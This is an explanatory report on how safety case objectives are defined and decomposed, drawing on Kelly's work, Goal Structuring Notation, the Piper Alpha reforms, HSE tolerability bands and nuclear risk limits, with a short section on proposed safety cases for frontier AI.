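# Safety case objectives: defining when a system is safe enough to deploy

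## What is a safety case, and what is its objective?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Developers or operators usually write one before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor, fly a new type of aircraft or release an AI model. A regulator or another reviewer then judges whether the argument holds. The practice developed in the British nuclear, chemical and offshore oil industries in the second half of the twentieth century. Railways, armed forces and makers of medical devices and self-driving cars have since adopted it, and researchers now propose it for frontier AI, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Every safety case needs an objective, which is the requirement a system must meet to count as safe enough to deploy.

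Suppose an aircraft manufacturer must decide whether the wheel brakes of a new airliner are ready for service. An electronic unit controls the brakes, and tests show that this type of unit fails about once every 870 hours of operation. The manufacturer can't decide from that figure alone whether to release the aircraft, because no one has yet set a limit on how often a crew may lose its brakes.

Tim Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, a set of lecture slides from the University of York, states the requirement for a braking system of this kind. The probability that the crew loses all wheel braking without warning must not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁷ per five-hour flight, or one flight in two million. Kelly connects the failure rate of a control unit to that limit with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could combine to cause it. One control unit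 has a probability of 5.75 × 10⁻³ of failing during the flight. If two units fail independently, the probability that both fail is the square of that number, about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. Kelly assigns the same probability to a loss of hydraulic supply and to a fault in the hydraulic components. Adding the three gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴ that the normal brakes fail, or one flight in 10,000. He gives the alternate brakes a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³ and doesn't count on the emergency brakes or a cockpit warning to reduce the risk. Multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 5 × 10⁻³ gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, which just meets the requirement.

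With a single control unit, the same arithmetic gives about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly sixty times the limit, even though the test result is the same for both designs. A single unit would have been good enough if the requirement had been one loss of braking in 30,000 flights.

### Hazard, risk and scope

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, as distinct from the accident that may follow. *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, another set of slides by Kelly, illustrates the difference with the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. By his approximate reconstruction, the aircraft was 750 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, at 170 knots, with no braking. Braking began about twelve seconds later, at the 1,700-metre mark, and the aircraft was still moving at about 70 knots when it reached the end of the runway. The hazard was that the aircraft was rolling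 at speed without braking. Conditions in the environment also contributed to the accident, including heavy rain, standing water, a wind that had shifted to a tailwind, and an earth wall. On a longer, drier runway, the same hazard might not have led to an accident.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and an objective normally limits it. In the braking example, the second control unit and the alternate brakes are safeguards, and the remaining chance of failure is one flight in two million.

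The scope of a safety case is the set of conditions under which it holds: the version of the system, the setting, the users, the period and the assumptions. Small changes in scope can invalidate the argument. For example, suppose a braking system with two control units just meets its failure limit over a five-hour flight. On a ten-hour flight, each unit has twice as long to fail, so the probability that both fail roughly quadruples and the system no longer meets the limit. Evidence is what people learn about the system by testing, observing, analysing or simulating it, and any estimates they can defend.

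### Three elements and four components

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), Kelly wrote that a safety case should use a clear, thorough and defensible argument to show that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". He had compared definitions in defence, aerospace and railway standards, and meant his definition to capture what most of them shared. A "system" here can be a network of pipes, software or a set of operating procedures.

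Kelly explains that the definition says "acceptably" because absolute safety is unobtainable, so whoever writes a safety case has to persuade a reader by measuring the system against "some definition or notion of tolerable risk". He explains that it mentions "context" because almost any system is unsafe if people use it in an unexpected way, and he gives the example of trying to argue that an ordinary house brick is safe. Kelly does not say how much risk is tolerable, but he observes that acceptable safety is rarely completely undefined, since industries have developed their own versions of it over time, as prescriptive requirements, development codes or assessment principles.

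Kelly divides a safety case into requirements, argument and evidence. In the real cases he reviewed, engineers neglected the argument. They would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables and leave the reader to guess how these related to the safety requirements. He calls evidence without argument "unexplained" and argument without evidence "unfounded". A case also needs requirements, although stating a requirement doesn't show that the system meets it. In the brakes example, without a requirement, the manufacturer would not know whether to fit one control unit or two, even if the failure rate and the fault tree were both flawless.

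The complaint about missing arguments dates back to at least 1995. John Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, quotes Kelly and two colleagues writing that year that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the reasoning in them. They often found a convincing argument this way. Kelly also accepts that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case but no safety case, because the document contains no compelling argument. Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram notation he went on to promote, was a response to this problem.

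He uses "requirements" and "objectives" almost interchangeably. In *Safety Case Patterns*, he and his York colleague John McDermid say the argument shows how the evidence "can be interpreted as compliance with the applicable safety objectives".

Two decades after Kelly's definition, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, set out four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their definition of a safety case is based on a British Ministry of Defence standard, which also refers to a structured argument and a given operating environment. The first three components match Kelly's elements. The fourth, scope, is what Kelly called context and included in his definition. Buhl and colleagues make it a separate component and say in a footnote that they took it from him.

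Buhl and colleagues sketch how the scope, objective, argument and evidence of a safety case would fit together for an AI model. The scope might be a model that anyone with a free account can reach through the developer's servers, with an automated monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. It would also allow for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, after which the developer must write a new case. The objective is a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause one even if it tries, and the evidence consists of capability tests, expert consultation and reports from outsiders the developer has asked to attack the model. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

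The report's central term comes from the same paper. Buhl and colleagues describe objectives as requirements that "operationalise what it means for the system to be safe enough to deploy", citing Kelly's 2017 handbook chapter "Safety Cases". They don't put this wording in quotation marks, so it is their own, and Kelly is their source for the idea. In 2003, Kelly himself wrote of a system being "acceptably safe to operate" and left what counts as acceptable to an accompanying explanation.

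The newer wording is stricter, because operationalising a vague idea means restating it in a form that someone can check. A developer who promises only that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk" has done little of this. Buhl and colleagues nonetheless expect early AI safety cases to rely on such broad statements, and hope for more specific ones as methods improve. They add that regulators typically set the objective, but that where developers set it themselves, reviewers should assess the choice of objective along with the argument. Otherwise a developer could pick an objective that its system already meets.

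### Objectives, claims, design rules and process requirements

People easily confuse an objective with the claim that a system meets it. In the braking example, the objective is that the crew must not lose all wheel braking without warning on more than one flight in two million. This is a demand, so it is neither true nor false. The claim is that this braking system, on this aircraft, meets that limit, and it may be false. The distinction matters when people disagree. An engineer who doubts that the two control units fail independently is disputing the claim. Further testing of the units cannot answer a passengers' association that thinks one flight in two million is too many, because the association is disputing the objective.

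"The aircraft must have two brake control units" is a design rule about the product, and an inspector can check it by opening a panel. Kelly describes such prescriptive requirements as a third party's expression of a safety argument. Somebody reasoned that two units would make the brakes safe enough. The rule records only that conclusion, and the fault tree shows what can go wrong when the reasoning is left out. Two units that share an electrical supply comply with the rule, but if that supply failed on one flight in a thousand, the crew would lose all braking about eleven times as often as the objective permits.

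"Engineers who did not write the brake software must review it" is a process requirement, because it concerns how people build and check the system. Independent review is sensible, but a team can carry it out faithfully and still miss an important fault. Kelly reports that safety engineers generally regard arguments from process as weaker than arguments from the system's own properties, though they widely use process arguments to add confidence. They rely on process arguments most for software.

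Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case must ultimately concern outcomes. It is not enough to show that a design follows a standard or that the developer used the best available tests. Both facts can serve as evidence, provided the argument explains why they make a safe outcome likely.

Industries use the word "objective" differently. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 "objectives", none of which specifies how safe the aircraft must be. One is that high-level software requirements should be verifiable. Rushby treats the objectives as subclaims, narrower statements that help establish a larger one.

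### From prescribed rules to arguments about outcomes

For most of industrial history, safety law consisted of design rules and inspections, and it often worked. Rushby cites an 1899 assessment of British boiler explosions. Between 1866 and 1875, 561 explosions killed 636 people; between 1886 and 1895, 317 explosions killed 185, although boilers by then ran at much higher pressures. The assessment attributed the improvement to better design and operation, and to technical changes such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. Design rules were also used in coal mining. In 1862, the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Legislation then required at least two outlets for every seam.

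Legislators write rules of this kind to prevent past accidents from recurring, so the rules give little protection against a new design that can fail in a new way. The British nuclear industry met this difficulty early and began writing safety cases for its designs after the 1957 accident at the Windscale nuclear site. Legislation made them compulsory in 1965. The early safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, British engineers had to assess an American reactor design that relied on computers for safety-critical functions, including shutdown. They had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals.

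Outside the nuclear industry, the decisive change of principle came in 1972, when a committee led by Lord Robens reported to the British government. It argued that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. No recent disaster had prompted the report. Two years later, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations that would have required hazardous sites to produce what was essentially a safety case. Before they could take effect, another accident released dioxin over Seveso in Italy, and the European Community adopted a directive, modelled on the British work, that required a "safety report".

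The offshore oil industry was still under the older regime on 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. Roger Vielvoye (1990), reporting on Cullen's findings for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, describes how the night shift tried to restart a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Occidental had a permit system to prevent this, but it failed. Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988, but Cullen judged their inspections too superficial to be of much use as a test of safety.

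Cullen found fault with both the enforcement of the rules and the rules themselves. He found that the government had persistently employed too few inspectors, but he also questioned whether inspection of this type could ever be an effective way to assess how an operator managed safety. Many of the rules, in Vielvoye's summary, imposed solutions rather than objectives and had fallen behind the technology. Cullen saw a danger that operators would put compliance ahead of wider safety considerations and that the rules would discourage sound innovations.

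Cullen made 106 recommendations. The principal one was that every operator should submit a safety case, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented this recommendation to the House of Commons in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen also recommended that regulations should mainly set goals, but he still expected to need some detailed prescription. This was therefore a change of emphasis, and the government accepted it in full.

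Kelly compares Piper Alpha with the Clapham rail crash in London. He writes that in both cases the people responsible knew about safety and had standards to follow, but had failed to demonstrate that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. In his slides, he also gives a practical reason for shifting this burden to developers, which is that they know more about their products than regulators do. A Commons debate on the Cullen report included the further point that detailed rules for every offshore procedure and situation would be impossible in practice, because the installations and their work were too varied and complex (Hansard, 1991).

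New regulations in 1992 required operators to reduce the risk to their workers from major accidents to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard open to interpretation. An *Oil & Gas Journal* article, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, described the objectives in the supporting rules as "broad, and largely unquantified". Operators could choose their own solutions, but they had to explain what the objectives required of each installation and why it met them.

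## How does goal structuring break an objective into claims that can be checked?

Until the 1990s, engineers almost always used ordinary prose to explain why an installation met a broad objective. Kelly reproduces a passage from a real industrial safety case that cites sections of two other documents, proposes operating limits for "hazard 17", and adds that someone will gather further data "to determine the extent of the problem". A reader can't tell whether its writers think hazard 17 is under control. Goal structuring replaces such passages with a diagram. The objective is at the top as a claim, narrower claims support it, and evidence supports the narrowest ones.

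### From Toulmin to a published standard

In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts that arguments share, whether in law, science or conversation. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra list four of them in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. A claim is an assertion that someone wants others to accept, and the grounds are the particular facts that support it. The warrant is the general rule that justifies inferring the claim from those facts, and the backing is the reason to trust that rule. For example, an engineer might claim that both control units of an airliner's brakes will fail on only one flight in 30,000. The grounds are the failure rate of each unit, the warrant is the rule that the probabilities of independent failures multiply, and the backing is probability theory.

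A research group at the University of York first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases. *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* recounts that industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, which the scheme did not let them do. The group found a solution in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do. Methods in that field, such as Axel van Lamsweerde's KAOS, repeatedly divide a broad goal into narrower ones. The group combined this goal division with Toulmin's scheme, so that each division of a goal was also a step in an argument.

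McDermid published an early account of goal structuring in 1994. In 1995, *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, applied goal structures to an experimental computer-aided braking system for cars. These papers explained the idea but did not settle the notation, and early industrial users such as Rolls-Royce applied it inconsistently. Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, defined the symbols more precisely and gave a step-by-step method for building an argument.

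Between 2007 and 2011, users from industry and universities agreed on a common standard for Goal Structuring Notation, which they issued in November 2011. Their group stalled in 2014, and in 2017 the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, took over the work. The second version, the working group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), mainly corrected and clarified the first. The third version, published under the same title in 2021, developed the notation for dividing a large argument into modules, which the second had covered in an annex. It also added ways to attach an argument about confidence to a particular link and to record objections.

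*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most commonly used notation for safety arguments. Adelard, a British consultancy that sells software for drawing GSN diagrams, has reported that 75 per cent of British military aircraft have a safety case in GSN. The University of York repeats that figure in an account of its own research impact. The figure is evidence that engineers use GSN, but not that it prevents accidents.

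Adelard also developed the main alternative, Claims-Argument-Evidence, which draws on Toulmin too. A claim in Adelard's notation corresponds to a goal in GSN, and evidence corresponds to a solution. Adelard's "argument" combines Toulmin's warrant and backing, which GSN users would write as a strategy and its justification. Bishop and colleagues count assumptions as a kind of evidence, alongside facts and sub-claims, whereas GSN gives assumptions their own symbol, so a reader can see which parts of the argument are unsupported. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer a deterministic argument, such as a proof or an exhaustive test, to a statistical one, and a statistical one to an appeal to good practice or staff experience.

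### The elements of a goal structure

A goal in GSN is a claim, drawn as a rectangle, such as the standard's example "System X can tolerate single component failures". A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a set of sub-goals supports the goal above, for instance by dealing with each hazard in turn. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence, such as a fault tree, that is kept in its own document.

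The other three elements record what the authors take for granted in the argument. Context gives the information a reader needs to interpret a goal or strategy, such as the list of hazards or the operating limits of an aircraft. An assumption is a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported. A justification explains why the authors consider a goal or strategy appropriate, perhaps because an industry standard permits it.

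Arrows with solid heads link a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link it to its context. The rules forbid loops, so a goal can't support itself, even indirectly through other goals. A small diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, which means nobody has argued for it yet. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

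In 1995, Wilson and colleagues' version of the notation included "criteria", which specified how to judge whether a goal had been satisfied. They expected engineers to state goals in general terms first and make them precise later by adding criteria. The current core notation has no such element, so if an objective contains a number, the author must put it in the wording of the goal or in its context. A diagram that leaves the number out can still follow all the notation's rules.

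The definition of a goal has also changed. Wilson and colleagues called it "a requirement, target or constraint to be met by the system", and their top goal was an instruction, "Provide Safe Computer Aided Braking System". The working group now defines a goal as a claim. In practice, a goal is first a requirement and later a claim. Before anyone has designed a protection system, "hazard H2 occurs less than once in a million years" is a requirement that the designers have to meet. Once they have built and analysed the system, it becomes a claim that a reviewer may reject.

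Kelly describes what can happen when engineers leave the safety argument until after the design. For a plant at the Sellafield nuclear site, designers completed a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards that made a convincing safety case impossible. The designers produced a new proposal in the same way, and it had other serious problems. On the third redesign, they treated the needs of the safety case as design requirements and arrived at a plant whose safety they could argue for.

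### Kelly's six steps, applied to a control system

Kelly's method starts from the objective and works down to the evidence. Kelly and McDermid illustrate goal structures with a small, heavily simplified argument about a control system.

Goal structuring begins by identifying the goals and writing each one as a single sentence that can be true or false. The top goal in the example is "Control System is Safe". "Make the control system safe" and "hazard analysis" would not work as goals, because the first is an instruction and the second names an activity, so neither can be true or false.

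Step two is to define the basis on which the goals are stated. In this example, "safe" means little without a specified system, use and level of tolerable risk. A document of tolerability targets sets that level, so "safe" here means acceptably safe. Comparative goals also need a defined basis. In an outline argument for a new car braking system, Kelly claims that it improves on existing ones, and he attaches a context element to specify which existing system is the baseline.

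In step three, the author chooses a strategy. The argument here has two parts: that the hazards have been dealt with, and that the developers wrote the software with a degree of care that suits those hazards. The simplified diagram omits the strategy boxes and connects the goals directly, as the notation allows.

Step four is to define the basis of the strategy. An argument that goes through the hazards one by one needs a list of them, which here comes from a functional hazard analysis, a study of what could happen if each function of the system failed. The software argument needs a definition of suitable care, for which it refers to a standard that sets integrity levels, or grades of rigour in software development.

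In step five, the author elaborates the strategy by writing the sub-goals. The author then repeats the process from step one for each sub-goal until the goals are narrow enough for evidence to support them directly. In step six, the author identifies that evidence, called a "solution". The finished example has seven claims below the top goal.

| Claim | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| All identified hazards are eliminated or sufficiently mitigated | Hazard list; tolerability targets | The claims about H1, H2 and H3 |
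| Hazard H1 has been eliminated | Hazard list | Formal verification |
| Hazard H2 occurs less than 10⁻⁶ times a year | Limit for catastrophic hazards | Fault tree |
| Hazard H3 occurs less than 10⁻³ times a year | Tolerability targets | Fault tree |
| The software was developed to an integrity level that suits the hazards | Hazard list; integrity-level guidelines | The claims about the two protection systems |
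| The primary protection system was developed to level 4 | Integrity-level guidelines | Records of the development process |
| The secondary protection system was developed to level 2 | Integrity-level guidelines | Records of the development process |

The authors use formal verification, a mathematical proof about the system, to show that it cannot enter the state called H1. They accept that H2 and H3 may occur and use fault trees to estimate how often.

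The limit of 10⁻⁶ a year, or once in a million years, is justified in the diagram as the limit for hazards of catastrophic severity. The limit for H3 is a thousand times looser and has no separate justification there, so a reader would have to consult the tolerability targets to find out whether H3 does correspondingly less harm. According to Kelly, engineers usually arrive at such targets early in a project. They identify the hazards of an outline design, grade each by severity and likelihood, and set a tolerable failure rate for each grade. Kelly and McDermid add that the definition of a tolerable risk typically comes from a regulator, a standard, or the engineers' own investigations, including discussions with customers. The limits therefore come from outside the argument, which may show that H2 is rarer than once in a million years without establishing that this is rare enough.

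### Could the objective be missed if every sub-claim were true?

According to the standard, an author who places two sub-goals under a goal is asserting that the truth of both is sufficient to establish the goal. In logical terms, the sub-claims S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, together with the stated context and assumptions, should imply the objective O. A reviewer can therefore test a decomposition without examining any evidence, by looking for a situation in which the sub-claims, context and assumptions all hold but O is false.

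The control-system argument fails this test. Suppose the hazard analysis missed a fourth hazard, H4, which is catastrophic and occurs about once in ten years. The claim that all *identified* hazards have been dealt with is still true, because H1 is still impossible and H2 and H3 are still within their limits. The developers also still followed the right procedures. But the system is unsafe, so the top claim in the diagram is false even though every other claim is true.

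The standard's example assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified" is a partial remedy. Adding it makes the step from the hazard claims to the top goal much stronger, because the existence of H4 would then contradict a stated assumption. But GSN defines an assumption as a statement without support. If there is serious doubt that the hazard list is complete, the authors should make its completeness a goal and look for evidence.

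Wilson and colleagues show what such evidence might look like. Their model of the car braking system had eleven flows of data between its parts. For each flow, they considered what would happen if the data were missing, arrived unprompted, came early, came late, or were wrong in a way the system could or could not detect. These six cases gave 66 deviations across the eleven flows, and a computer program listed them so that nobody would overlook one. The team identified seven hazards, including total loss of braking and locked wheels. The analysis supports the claim that they considered every deviation of these kinds, but it can't reveal a hazard that involves no faulty data, such as drivers braking later because they trust the system.

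The same study shows how analysis can add sub-goals to an argument. The braking system had a basic algorithm and two more sophisticated ones. A fault tree for one hazard, braking out of proportion to the driver's demand, showed that a wrong value from either sophisticated algorithm would be enough to cause the hazard if the value got through. This conflicted with an earlier goal that no single failure should lead to a hazard, so the authors added goals that the sophisticated algorithms should produce no output when they fail and that the basic algorithm should run on triplicated equipment.

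Limits on individual hazards can also add up to more risk than the objective allows. Suppose the objective is fewer than one catastrophe per million years, and engineers identify 20 hazards, each of which would cause one. Each sub-claim limits one hazard to less than 10⁻⁶ occurrences a year. If every hazard occurs at just under that rate, all 20 sub-claims are true, but together the hazards cause almost 2 × 10⁻⁵ catastrophes a year, or about one every 50,000 years. An author can prevent this by limiting each hazard to a twentieth of the total allowed rate, or by adding a claim that the combined rate meets the objective.

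The software half of the control-system argument has a different weakness. It is an argument from process, so it makes safety more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Discussing a similar example, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also asks whether the authors have shown that levels 4 and 2 are right for the hazards involved, and suggests that this challenge could lead them to add a justification.

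A real safety case is unlikely to pass the test as strictly as a mathematical proof would. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* traces all these notations to Toulmin's account of inductive argument, in which the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that solving the sub-goals "entails" solving the goal. The strict test is still worth applying because the safety case must then address each exception a reviewer finds, by ruling it out with another claim, recording it as an assumption, or arguing that it is too improbable to matter. Whether an exception is improbable enough depends on the objective. A gap that could cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 years may be tolerable if the objective permits one every thousand years, but not if it permits one every million.

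### A press with fault-free logic

Kelly also gives the example of an industrial press, which could crush an operator's hand. The top goal is that the logic of its control system is "fault free". One strategy is to show that the system satisfies all its safety requirements. The press must halt if the operator's controls jam on, abort if the operator lets go before it reaches the point where it can no longer stop, and halt and sound a klaxon if any single component fails. The other strategy is to show that the identified software hazards are absent. For example, Kelly claims that the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails, and supports this with a fault tree and test results.

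If all these claims are true, they give good grounds for the top goal, but the top goal isn't that the press is acceptably safe. Kelly's sub-goals allow for the press closing because of component failures. A press with worn relays could trap someone's hand once every ten years even if its logic had no faults.

To show that the system is acceptably safe, the argument must also claim that, with fault-free logic, the remaining risk of injury is below a stated limit. This would require evidence of how often components fail, particularly in combinations that the control system does not catch. It would also require an argument that the safety requirements were the right ones, because software can fully meet its specification and still be dangerous if the specification is incomplete.

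Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about components that a manufacturer buys ready-made. Nobody can judge the safety of such a component in isolation, because it depends on where the component will operate. The supplier can argue that the component is accurate, responds in time and meets its published specification. Whoever builds it into a larger system must show that it suits that use and doesn't interfere with other components. "Fault free" is the kind of claim a supplier makes, and it belongs some way below the top of a safety case.

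### Safety case patterns

Engineers often reuse an argument from an earlier project by copying the text. Kelly and McDermid warn that the new system may differ from the old one in ways that undermine the argument, and that copying can spread a mistake through many safety cases without leaving a trace. They proposed a more disciplined form of reuse called safety case patterns, an idea they took from software design, which had taken it from the architect Christopher Alexander. A pattern is a goal structure with blanks, such as "{System X} is safe", and symbols for parts that the author must repeat or choose between. Written notes explain the pattern's purpose, when it is suitable and likely mistakes in using it.

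One simple pattern breaks the claim that a system is safe into claims that each of its safety-related functions is safe. These claims aren't enough on their own, because two safe functions can be dangerous in combination. For example, a lift may have a sound mechanism for opening its doors and another for moving between floors, but passengers are in danger if both operate at once. The pattern therefore also requires a claim that the functions are independent or that their interactions cause no hazard, so an author who follows it can't easily forget to consider interactions.

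Kelly's pattern for ALARP, the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", divides the hazards into three groups. The safety case must show that no intolerable risks remain, that every tolerable risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and that all other risks are negligible. For each tolerable risk, it must also make three more claims: the hazard is a necessary part of something beneficial, the developers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and any further reduction would require disproportionate expense. If engineers reduce an intolerable hazard to a tolerable level, the safety case must make the same claims about it.

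The author of the argument must define "intolerable", "tolerable", "negligible" and "disproportionate". Kelly warns that the first three definitions must cover every possible level of risk. Suppose a company grades risks from A to D and defines A as intolerable, B as tolerable and D as negligible. No claim in the argument then applies to a hazard of grade C, and a reviewer could approve every branch without noticing the gap. Kelly also warns that without an agreed point at which to stop reducing risk, engineers may put very different amounts of effort into hazards of the same level.

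Kelly and McDermid list an industrial press argument as a known use of the ALARP pattern. A pattern like this could fill the gap in the claim about fault-free logic, because it requires the author to classify the remaining risks and account for each one. It doesn't establish how much risk to classify as tolerable.

### When an objective or its context changes

A safety case written before a system enters service relies on predictions, and some of them will turn out to be wrong. Laws, designs and working habits also change. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give the example of a warning buzzer in train cabs. The original argument may assume that drivers respond to the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers can get used to cancelling it without thinking, which makes the assumption false even though the train hasn't changed.

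One approach divides the response to a change into a damage phase and a recovery phase. Engineers first recognise the change and find the element of the diagram it affects. They then trace the consequences along the arrows. A change to a goal, strategy or solution casts doubt on the goals above it, the elements that support it and its relationship to its context. A change to a context element affects the goal it is attached to and everything below that goal, because sub-goals inherit context. The doubt may spread upwards from any of these points.

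Suppose a regulator tightens the limit for catastrophic hazards in the control-system example from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ a year. The claim "Control System is Safe" keeps its wording, but its meaning changes because it depends on the tolerability targets. A fault-tree estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year for H2 met the old limit but exceeds the new one, even though the estimate is as accurate as before. The engineers must also check H1, H3 and the integrity levels, since all of them depend on the hazards or the targets. H1 is impossible, so the lower limit doesn't affect it. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording such decisions and the reasons for them, because wrongly judging a change to be harmless can hide its consequences.

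Changes to evidence usually start at the bottom of the goal structure. In Kelly and McDermid's worked example, the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor must respond within five seconds. One analysis of the program gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discovered a flaw in the software tool that had produced the first figure. The flaw undermined the claim of 2.7 seconds and threatened the five-second goal above it, but the tests still supported that goal with time to spare. The tests could not fully replace the analysis, since they may never trigger the slowest response. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, postpone repairing it, or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, they would have to restate the sub-claim, but the five-second goal could stay the same because of the margin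 between them, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone.

The diagram doesn't record every dependency. Fault trees often take their failure rates from a separate table of component failures, and if an engineer corrects the table, no arrow in the goal structure leads from the table to the fault tree. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge this limitation and say engineers must trace such links between items of evidence before they use the diagram.

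In the recovery phase, the engineers work down from the highest damaged claim. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the argument could be restored with new evidence, a narrower context or changed ("e.g. weakened") requirements. If the control system can't meet the limit of 10⁻⁷, its designers might add a backup, or its operator might run it only under conditions in which H2 is less likely. Relaxing the limit to 10⁻⁶ would also make every claim in the diagram true again, but it wouldn't make the control system any safer.

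## How do older industries decide how much risk is acceptable?

A public inquiry into one nuclear power station, Sizewell B in Suffolk, strongly influenced British limits on industrial risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public from nuclear power was tolerable. Until then, officials had mostly left the subject to experts, some of whom thought that ordinary people could not understand the figures or did not want to hear them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a planned station at Hinkley Point.

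In that document, HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible, while those who accept a risk take it more or less as it is.

### Three bands of risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extended the nuclear scheme to hazards in general. Until then, regulators had relied on three rules, each with a serious fault. They could cap the risk to which anyone could be exposed, but this often meant planning for unrealistic worst cases at great expense. They could weigh the cost of each safety measure against its benefit, but this set no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Or they could demand the best available technology everywhere, but this would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicines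 factories.

HSE combined the rules by dividing risk into three bands. It defines the boundaries between them by an individual's yearly risk of death, whereas Kelly's ALARP pattern leaves the boundaries to whoever writes the safety case.

| Band | Worker | Member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
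| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep up precautions and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks British workers already tolerated. It found that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group, such as coalface workers or roofers, ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE thought the limit for the public should clearly be at least ten times lower, and 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was about the risk of electrocution at home, a risk that doesn't lead people to change how they live.

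For comparison, a British man of 20 at the time had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year from any cause. A job at the upper limit would more than double that chance, while a hazard at one in a million would raise it by about 0.1%.

HSE describes the figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers, 1 in 15,000 mining and quarrying workers, and 1 in 390,000 service workers died at work. Most industries are therefore in the middle band, where the operator's duty depends on what is reasonably practicable.

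### Whose risk do the nuclear limits cover?

A risk limit has to specify whose risk it covers. At Hinkley Point, Barnes suggested that the average risk to workers on a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on whether the operator counts contractors, temporary staff and people who never go near the radiation, which means an operator could meet the limit by hiring more office workers.

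The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, has built on HSE's bands. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, calls the upper boundary the "basic safety level" and the lower one the "regulatory focus level". Its main limits on accidents are below, with radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv).

| What the figure limits | Whose risk | Basic safety level, per year | Regulatory focus level, per year |
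|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death from radiation in accidents | An individual on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Frequency of any single accident giving a dose above 2,000 mSv | A person on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Total frequency of accidents at one facility giving a dose above 1,000 mSv | A person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Total frequency of accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people, at once or eventually | Everyone, on and off the site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

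Accidents that cause smaller doses are allowed to happen more often. An accident that gives somebody off the site no more than 1 mSv is allowed up to once a year. For comparison, workers at British nuclear power stations usually received less than 2 mSv a year in the early 1990s.

The dose limit for people on the site applies to each accident separately. As with separate limits on hazards in a goal structure, a plant could therefore meet the limit for every accident and still be too dangerous overall. The limit on an individual's risk of death guards against this because it covers accidents together.

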